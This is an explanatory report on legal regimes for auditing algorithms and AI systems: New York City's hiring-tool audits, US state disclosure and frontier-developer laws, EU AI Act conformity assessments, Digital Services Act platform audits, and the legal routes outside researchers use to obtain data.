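Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 women and 55% of men, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.91. If all 20 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.76 to 1.06. When the researchers applied this calculation to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation makes the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group. When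 they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors also miscalculated the required ratios. Each ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it can never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these errors arose because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. Tools were also hard to follow over time. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, some employers or auditors replaced the old report at the same web address, and the reports often did not show whether the tool had changed.

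### Enforcement in New York City

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites complaints about employers that did not arrange an audit, post a summary or give notice, but it does not list a discriminatory result as a ground for complaint. The law therefore requires an audit of outcomes, but DCWP enforces only the procedural requirements. Candidates can still sue for discrimination under other laws.

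In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 complaint hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

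The department received very few complaints in those two years, but given the hotline results, that is weak evidence that employers were complying. A rejected candidate is also unlikely to know that software was involved if the employer never gave notice. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department seldom asked the city's technology office for help, although it knew that it lacked technical expertise.

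The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. These plans are not yet evidence of enforcement, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires research into how automated hiring tools affect employees.

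### Disclosure instead of audits in Colorado and elsewhere

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

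The replacement covers automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer, for example in employment or education. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops the impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what companies must provide instead:

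- disclosure to consumers
- an explanation after an unfavourable decision
- a way to correct wrong information
- meaningful review by a person

These rights do not include an outside audit. They could help someone like the loan applicant whose recorded debts were too high, since she could ask for an explanation, correct the figure and have a person review her case. But neither she nor anyone else could use them to find out whether the lender wrongly refuses one group more often than another.

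Connecticut has followed a similar course. According to Cunningham and Witt, its law SB 5 will require employers from October 2027 to tell applicants and employees about automated tools, but not to audit the tools. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to forbid employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and to require them to give notice that they use AI. The amendments don't require employers to measure that effect. New York City's Local Law 144 does, but it doesn't forbid any result.

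### Illinois audits of the largest AI developers

Illinois has a separate law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California is separately deciding who may verify AI systems.

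The audit duty applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. A company that first crosses the threshold after that has 90 days before the duty applies.

Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must know about frontier model safety, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

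Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the audit report must evaluate the company's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the Act. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The redactions may protect trade secrets or security, but readers cannot judge whether they also hide a serious failure. Giving auditors the right to state publicly whether the company had removed anything important, as METR's investigators could at OpenAI, would reduce that problem.

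This is an audit of procedures. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above a set limit. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test, who saw the result and whether the release went ahead. A hold-out sample would not help. The auditor would need test records, internal messages and staff interviews, and would depend on the developer for all of them, much as the investigators at OpenAI first had to work with transcripts the company had selected.

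The Act does not require the auditor to measure how a model affects its users or the people it is used to judge. If an employer used a chatbot to rank CVs and it consistently ranked older applicants lower, the chatbot's developer could still pass the audit, because this is not a catastrophic risk. A pass also does not establish that the framework is strict enough. A developer that sets its own limit for dangerous abilities can loosen it, although it must publish the framework, so outsiders can at least criticise a weak one.

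The law firm Hooper Lundy describes the audits more broadly, as evaluations of model risks, safety controls and mitigation measures. Under this description, an auditor might well repeat some of the developer's safety tests to check whether its controls work, but those tests would still concern the dangers the framework covers, not differences between groups of people.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Damage to a company's reputation from a bad public report may be a stronger incentive than the penalties.

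The Act also bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Chicago therefore probably could not adopt its own version of New York City's hiring law. Although the Act introduced audits of the largest developers, it may prevent local audits of systems that affect job applicants.

### The White House accord and pressure on state laws

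At the federal level, outside audits of AI developers rely on commitments from the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing.

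The administration's AI task force later met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will presumably examine. If the companies can still influence the standards after hiring the auditors, they will have an unusual amount of control over their own audits.

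A company that misses a voluntary deadline under the accord faces embarrassment but no fine. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The auditors' stated purpose is to monitor model safety, which is closer to the Illinois audits than to New York City's comparison of selection rates.

The administration has meanwhile tried to limit what states can do. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* mentions an executive order that challenges state AI laws, and Goodwin lists the administration's efforts to override such laws among the pressures that led Colorado to replace its 2024 Act. An executive order cannot override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. But Colorado's legislature gave up its impact assessments before any final ruling, so such pressure can matter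 even if no state law is formally overridden.

### Arguments for and against mandatory audits

Supporters of the Illinois Act argue that the public should not have to rely on developers' own claims about safety. Cooley (2026) presents the audits as a move from companies' own documents to independent verification. According to the news site MeriTalk, the governor's office called the law the strongest AI accountability framework in the country. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The argument for audits is strongest for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as that a company ran a safety test before it released a model.

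New York City's law is meant to work differently, by making employers publish their impact ratios so that job seekers can avoid unfair tools and employers will prefer fair ones. The evidence that this works is poor. Trained students often failed to find the audit reports in half an hour, and *Null Compliance* concluded that none of the reports explained enough to guide a job seeker's choice.

Opponents of state regulation mostly point to its cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that during the negotiations in Colorado, many technology companies warned that the 2024 Act would drive business out of the state. Supporters of more regulation emphasised consumer protection. The cost argument is weaker against Local Law 144 than against the Illinois audits, because the calculations Local Law 144 requires are simple once the auditor has the data, while the Illinois audits require scarce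 expertise and access to confidential material. But Illinois requires audits only of companies that can easily afford an auditor.

A more serious objection to publishing audits is that it puts honest employers at a disadvantage. Posting a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and an employer can avoid creating that evidence by never testing its tool. Lawmakers could protect employers that publish, but that might weaken the claims of people whom a tool treated unfairly. Connecticut offers a compromise by letting courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This rewards testing without granting immunity, but employers still decide whether to test.

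Critics who favour audits worry more about false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor said tools had "passed" even when race and sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. They recommend that employers send every audit to a public register, keep old reports online, identify the version of the tool, and test for bias against more groups than the law now lists. These changes would make weak audits easier to detect, but they would not help with employers that decide the law does not apply to them. That problem would require a clearer definition of the tools the law covers, or an agency that inspects employers without waiting for complaints.

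## Audit duties in the European Union

A credit-scoring model sold in Europe will have to pass a conformity assessment under the AI Act, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold or used. The company that built the model can do this assessment without anyone from outside. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit like the one New York City requires for hiring tools. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms.

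### Who carries out a conformity assessment

The route depends on what the system does, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and the other uses listed in the Act, except biometrics | The provider alone |
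| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is a testing organisation that a member state has approved for this work. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products on sale) takes the notified body's place. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU accepts as a way to meet the law. If none exists when the duties begin, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

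A provider that assesses itself confirms that its quality management complies with the Act, compares its technical documents with the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as those documents describe. No outsider sees the evidence unless an authority asks for it later. The Commission may extend the notified-body route to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

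Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider described them in its original documents. A lender that built a model and retrains it every month could probably use this exemption, and would then in effect approve its own future models.

Like the logging duties, these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules that define which systems are high-risk start on the same dates, so authorities cannot enforce any high-risk requirements before then. Notified bodies that already test products under other safety laws may also assess the AI in them, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

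### How far the assessment requires separate test data

The Act distinguishes between training data, validation data for tuning the model, and testing data for an independent evaluation before release. Validation data may be part of the training set. The Act does not expressly forbid taking testing data from the training set too, but the evaluation would then hardly be independent.

Under Article 10, the testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. If a system follows hand-written rules instead of learning from data, Article 10 applies only to its testing data.

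These duties come close to a hold-out audit, except that the provider carries it out. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, a minimum sample size or a confidence level. The earlier model with an 8-point gap in false positive rates would pass if its provider had set the tolerance at 10 points, although an authority could later dispute that the threshold was appropriate.

The provider must give a notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data where the body's task requires it. The body can ask for further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model and its parameters. A notified body can therefore run its own hold-out test, but the Act does not make such tests routine.

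### What authorities may demand

Public authorities have stronger rights to information than most auditors:

| Authority | What it may demand | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Documents and the training, validation and testing data | It needs them for its tasks |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Source code | It needs the code to judge compliance, and checks based on data and documents have run out or proved insufficient |
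| Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights (Article 77) | Information and documents held under the Act | They need them for their mandate |
| The same bodies (Article 77) | A technical test of a high-risk system, which the market surveillance authority organises | The documents do not settle whether someone broke the law |

A market surveillance authority may see both the training and the testing data, so it can check whether anyone appears in both instead of relying on the provider's assurance that the sets are separate. Outside auditors can seldom do this. But the provider's testing data date from before release, so the authority also needs logs and later outcomes to find out how the system treats people in use.

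Under the Omnibus, equality bodies now send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing documents from the company without undue delay. The amendment sets no deadline in days. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, such as those the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used to obtain the tax authority's records.

The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, with some exceptions, and AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. It can inspect premises, question staff and order a company to provide access to its system and explain it. If a company refuses an inspection that the Office has formally ordered, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover.

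Private auditors have none of these powers. Under the Act, authorities that use these powers of compulsion must protect trade secrets, justify certain requests and answer to the courts, which are duties suited to public bodies. An auditor hired by the company has only the rights in the contract, and an auditor whom nobody hired has no right of access under these articles. The AI Office may appoint external auditors to assist it, but they would work for the regulator. They could not use the data they collect in their own studies, because the Office may use it only for the purposes of the AI Act.

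### Sensitive data for bias testing

EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnic origin or health, even to compare error rates between groups. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. A bank that bought its credit model can now use the exception to test the model on its own customers. Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, long before the high-risk requirements begin.

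The processing must be strictly necessary, a limit that EU data protection authorities had asked for in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Besides meeting the conditions described earlier on substitute data, deletion and outside access, a company must replace or separate identifying details, control and document who sees the data, and record why it needed the data. Companies should find it fairly easy to meet the condition that synthetic data would not be enough, since Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records hid real disparities.

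The ban on access by "other parties" is a greater obstacle to outside audits. An auditor could write the analysis, have the company run it, and receive only tables of totals, but would have to trust the company to keep accurate records and run the program correctly. A hired auditor might argue that it processes the data on the company's behalf and is therefore not another party. That argument is uncertain, and it weakens the auditor's claim to independence. The extension to deployers and other AI is also only a permission, so a bank can choose not to use it and not to measure its error rates by ethnic origin.

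### External evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer's own staff may carry out the whole evaluation.

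The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such a model. They are exempt if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early and openly but found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. While qualified evaluators are scarce, this second exception could excuse many companies. A developer can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

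Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model itself instead of relying on an evaluator the company chose. It may do so to determine whether the developer complies, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan. These evaluations are mainly meant to find rare and severe dangers, which a random hold-out sample would probably miss.

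### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the DSA comes much closer to a general duty to undergo outside audits. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each one commissions and pays for an independent audit at least once a year (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The auditor checks compliance with every duty in the DSA's chapter on platform responsibilities, from content moderation to assessing risks to society, and with any voluntary codes the platform has joined. If an AI system is part of such a platform, the Omnibus recitals treat the DSA risk assessment and audit as the starting point for examining it.

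*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor all necessary data, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The auditor plans the methods in advance and sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would affect the verdict. This threshold is the nearest equivalent to the tolerance in a hold-out audit.

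The auditor must reach "reasonable" assurance, which the rules define as high but not absolute, without setting a percentage. When the auditor relies on a sample, the platform may not interfere in its selection. The sample must represent the whole audit period and take account of changes to the service, personalisation and, where appropriate, groups such as minors. The auditor must justify the sample's size in the report. In the recitals, the European Commission suggests that an auditor might state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

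The binding rules always require tests of a platform's internal controls, but they require tests of its algorithms only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. The non-binding recitals recommend algorithmic tests of several kinds, such as independently reproducing a platform's accuracy figures or attacking the system to find weaknesses. An auditor who never has doubts can largely avoid this work without clearly breaking the rules.

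For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform publishes the report three months after the audit ends, according to the European Union's summary of the rules.

### Results of the 2024 and 2025 audits

Figures for the first two rounds come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on an analysis by KPMG, itself an auditor of platforms:

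| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Services with at least one negative conclusion | 18 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

For 2025, Compact gives the overall opinions on only 21 of the 23 services. The overall opinions look much worse than the individual conclusions because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform received 50 conclusions, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative, it would have about a 95% chance of at least one negative conclusion. Readers can therefore infer little from a negative overall opinion about how serious the failures were. According to KPMG, duties on content moderation drew the most negative conclusions in 2025.

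The fall from 11% to 6% is weak evidence that platforms improved. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. The figures would therefore look better if an auditor replaced a negative conclusion with no conclusion. The set of platforms also changed between the rounds, and KPMG (2026) notes that Commission investigations continued to limit the overall conclusions.

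### Duties that auditors declined to judge

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) compared how auditors judged compliance with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health or public debate. Of the 19 first-round audits, only X's contained negative conclusions on these duties. The auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

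Other firms had already taken BDO's approach. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives examples including 14 provisions that EY left without a conclusion for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The firms' trade group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

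The delegated rules let auditors withhold a conclusion, with an explanation, if they cannot obtain reasonable assurance. But Holznagel points out that Article 37 has no exemption for duties under investigation, and that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. Holznagel's argument is stronger because an investigation does not remove the evidence an auditor already has, and FTI reached conclusions in the same situation.

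X was free to change auditors, and some other EU audit regimes require companies to do so periodically to protect independence. But the platform chooses the replacement, so a company with an auditor that criticizes it can look for a firm whose policy is to stay silent on the disputed duties.

### Platform benchmarks and shallow testing

Holznagel also objects that auditors let platforms decide what the law means. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report on Facebook paired the text of the DSA with Meta's own definitions. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook starts doing so at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called such a definition insufficient.

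The auditors can cite the Commission's rules, under which they must base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Under the recitals, an auditor with reservations about a benchmark the platform met should conclude "positive with comments". Holznagel replies that the DSA itself requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, and that this requirement takes priority over the delegated rules. That seems legally correct, but the rules encourage the practice Holznagel criticises, so the auditors are not solely to blame.

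*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how deeply auditors tested algorithms in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covers three duties: control over recommendations, protection of minors from targeted advertising, and limits on advertising that uses sensitive data. YouTube's auditor reported that changing a setting influenced the recommendations, but not by how much. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not verify the effect of such settings over the whole period, and reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who acknowledge limits reach negative conclusions, while those who reach positive ones make unsupported claims. Four reports from two audit firms are too few to establish this, but such a pattern would create a bad incentive not to disclose limits.

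In several first-round reports, EY, KPMG and Deloitte also state that they give no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. This is a large omission in audits under a law that is partly about the risks of recommendation systems.

These criticisms have reasonable replies. The first audits had no settled benchmarks, and the public versions leave out confidential annexes that may describe more testing. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid standards could fit some platforms badly. Zornetta compares the audits to those of banks, where auditors examine the procedures for spotting suspicious transactions rather than every transaction, although financial auditors have had decades to develop common methods. Critics also found useful information in the reports. Holznagel values the publication of internal benchmarks, and Zornetta uses the findings to show that platforms'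 own transparency reports remain unreliable even when the law requires them.

### DSA audits compared with hold-out audits

| | DSA audit | Hold-out audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with legal duties and voluntary commitments | Differences in error or selection rates |
| Standard | Criteria based on the platform's benchmarks | A tolerance chosen before seeing the data |
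| Certainty | High but not absolute, by professional judgement | A stated error rate, such as 5% |
| Usual evidence | Documents, interviews, controls and some tests | Predictions and, for error rates, true outcomes |
| Access | Data, systems, staff and premises | A file of records |

A DSA auditor has a legal right to far more access than a hold-out audit needs, yet the published reports contain few measurements of what the algorithms do. Outside researchers have found problems with much less access. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for why a user sees a video. Accounts that had never commented on anything were shown the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who only checked that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false.

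The two methods could be combined, most obviously for the rule against showing minors advertising based on profiling. The rule applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. YouTube's auditor reported that the service sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no error rate. For Facebook, EY accepted the user's stated age as enough for reasonable certainty, so it did not need to measure how often that age was false.

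An auditor could instead recruit 1,000 minors with proof of age whose accounts the platform had not used to build its age-detection model. If the platform treated 150 of them as adults, the measured error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about 2.2 percentage points. In its recitals, the Commission already tells auditors to assess whether age checks are effective, and the platform would have to supply the classifications. Recruitment would be harder because minors who lie about their age are less likely to volunteer, so the true error rate would probably be higher than the measured one.

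## Legal access for auditors the company did not hire

An auditor without a contract needs another legal way to obtain data. There are five main routes:

| Route | What it can provide | Legal standing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records request | Records a public body holds, occasionally the model itself | A statutory right, with exceptions for privacy and trade secrets | Seldom reaches private companies |
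| Court order | Evidence relevant to a lawsuit | Binding on whoever receives it | Someone has to sue first |
| Users' own data | What a system recorded about volunteers or showed them | A right in the EU, often subject to a company's terms elsewhere | Volunteers are not a random sample |
| Automated collection (scraping) | Public posts, prices and search results | Partly unsettled in the United States | Blocked accounts and lawsuits |
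| Statutory research access | Public and internal platform data | A right in the EU | Covers only the largest platforms and certain risks |

ProPublica used public records to audit COMPAS, and Koulish and Evans needed court orders for their audit of the immigration agency's tool. EU data protection law lets people request their own records. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can also demand an explanation of how the system used their data. The case involved a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. A company that cites trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. These rights help a person contest a single decision, but an auditor who wants error rates must persuade hundreds of people to make requests.

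### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The fullest access that outsiders have obtained through public records came from Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. In *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes how it analyzed the model.

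The reporters sent requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the source code, a list of the model's inputs and the city's own evaluations. After a year of negotiation, it also released the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The chart file also contained the real records behind the charts, without names. The city later confirmed that it had included the records by mistake. The reporters took legal advice and relied on exemptions for journalism to keep the data until publication.

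With the model running on their own computers, they could test it in two ways. They first compared the scores of the men and women in the data, which included the effect of any other differences between the two groups, such as age or family situation. To isolate the effect of the gender entry, they then made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. They repeated this for all 315 inputs and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch, among others.

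Even so, the reporters could not calculate a false positive rate for any group, because Rotterdam refused to disclose who had actually committed fraud. ProPublica, by contrast, had outcomes for COMPAS but not its code. The Rotterdam data also came from people the city had already investigated, who were not representative of all recipients. As a check, the reporters ran the tests on synthetic data modelled on the same records, which guards against results caused by memorised cases but does not make the sample representative.

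The investigation also found that Rotterdam's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among high scorers. The city confirmed that it had never used the test. An alderman had nevertheless told a Dutch broadcaster that the algorithm had no bias in its input or output, according to the reporters' account for the Pulitzer Center. The city told Lighthouse that it suspended the model after other internal assessments found bias it could not remove. In a later Lighthouse Reports investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, France's family allowance fund confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

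Other auditors can hardly count on the same access. Rotterdam was the only city to provide its model, and the training data came by accident. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that the public did not get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after it was introduced.

### Who may use Article 40

Private platforms have become harder to study. X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers have a legal claim to data from the largest platforms and search engines, provided their research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections.

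Researchers apply directly to the company for data already public on its platform. They do not have to work at a university, so non-profit groups can apply, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They may use the data only for the research for which they requested it, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

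Internal data is available only to "vetted researchers", whom a national regulator must approve for each project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a university or another organisation that mainly does research and is either non-profit or has a public-interest mission. They must also explain why they need the data, how they will protect it and who funds them, and promise to publish their results free of charge. Newsrooms such as ProPublica and Lighthouse would probably not qualify. Researchers outside the EU can qualify, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

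Vetted researchers may request data including what individual users saw, how a platform personalised their recommendations, the results of experiments on users, and records of content moderation. An auditor could request a random sample of moderation decisions in several languages, have independent reviewers judge the same posts, and compare how often the platform wrongly removed posts in each language. This would be a hold-out audit if the platform had not trained its system on those posts. But Article 40 provides access to data and does not clearly give researchers the right to submit new inputs to a model.

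### How a platform may object

The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on each application, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the deadline and the form of access, such as a file transfer or a secure computing environment. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that providing the data would create significant risks to security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The regulator has 15 days to reply.

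Commercial interests alone do not justify an automatic refusal under the rules, though they can justify stricter conditions. A platform that disagrees with the regulator's reply can request mediation at its own expense. This can add 65 working days, and the regulator does not have to take part. The platform can also go to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that a company in Ireland may need to appeal quickly if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all.

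Privacy is a weaker objection to sharing data under Article 40 than elsewhere in EU law. Unlike the AI Act's exception for bias testing, Article 40 legally obliges platforms to share the data named in a request. The European Commission states in the recitals that this obligation gives platforms a lawful basis for sharing even sensitive data. Researchers still need their own lawful basis.

### The first applications

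*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a third researcher applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven requirements. All three researchers worked at Dutch universities, but their documents did not count as proof because they were not in one of the regulator's official languages. The researchers also had not justified the amount of data or shown that they would keep it secure enough.

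Two of the three had taken part in a pilot programme on data access, so inexperience does not fully explain the result. They applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the case, but the Dutch assessment was only advisory and Irish law governed the decision. They advise universities to involve lawyers and security staff from the start. They still defend strict vetting because the data can expose some of Europe's most sensitive vulnerabilities.

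Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns recorded in mid-September that they had approved none. This may be partly because the work is concentrated in Ireland, whose regulator is responsible for most of the large platforms. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial, so applicants often have to guess what data exists.

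### Enforcement against X and other platforms

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more actively. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 5 December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for obstructing research, misleading blue ticks and an inadequate advertising archive (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The total therefore does not show the penalty for obstructing research alone.

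X had prevented researchers from collecting public data independently and had obstructed those who applied for it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 90 working days to correct this. Under the decision, a platform's barriers to independent collection can break the law, whereas American companies usually accuse the researchers of breaking it. The decision did not test the route for internal data.

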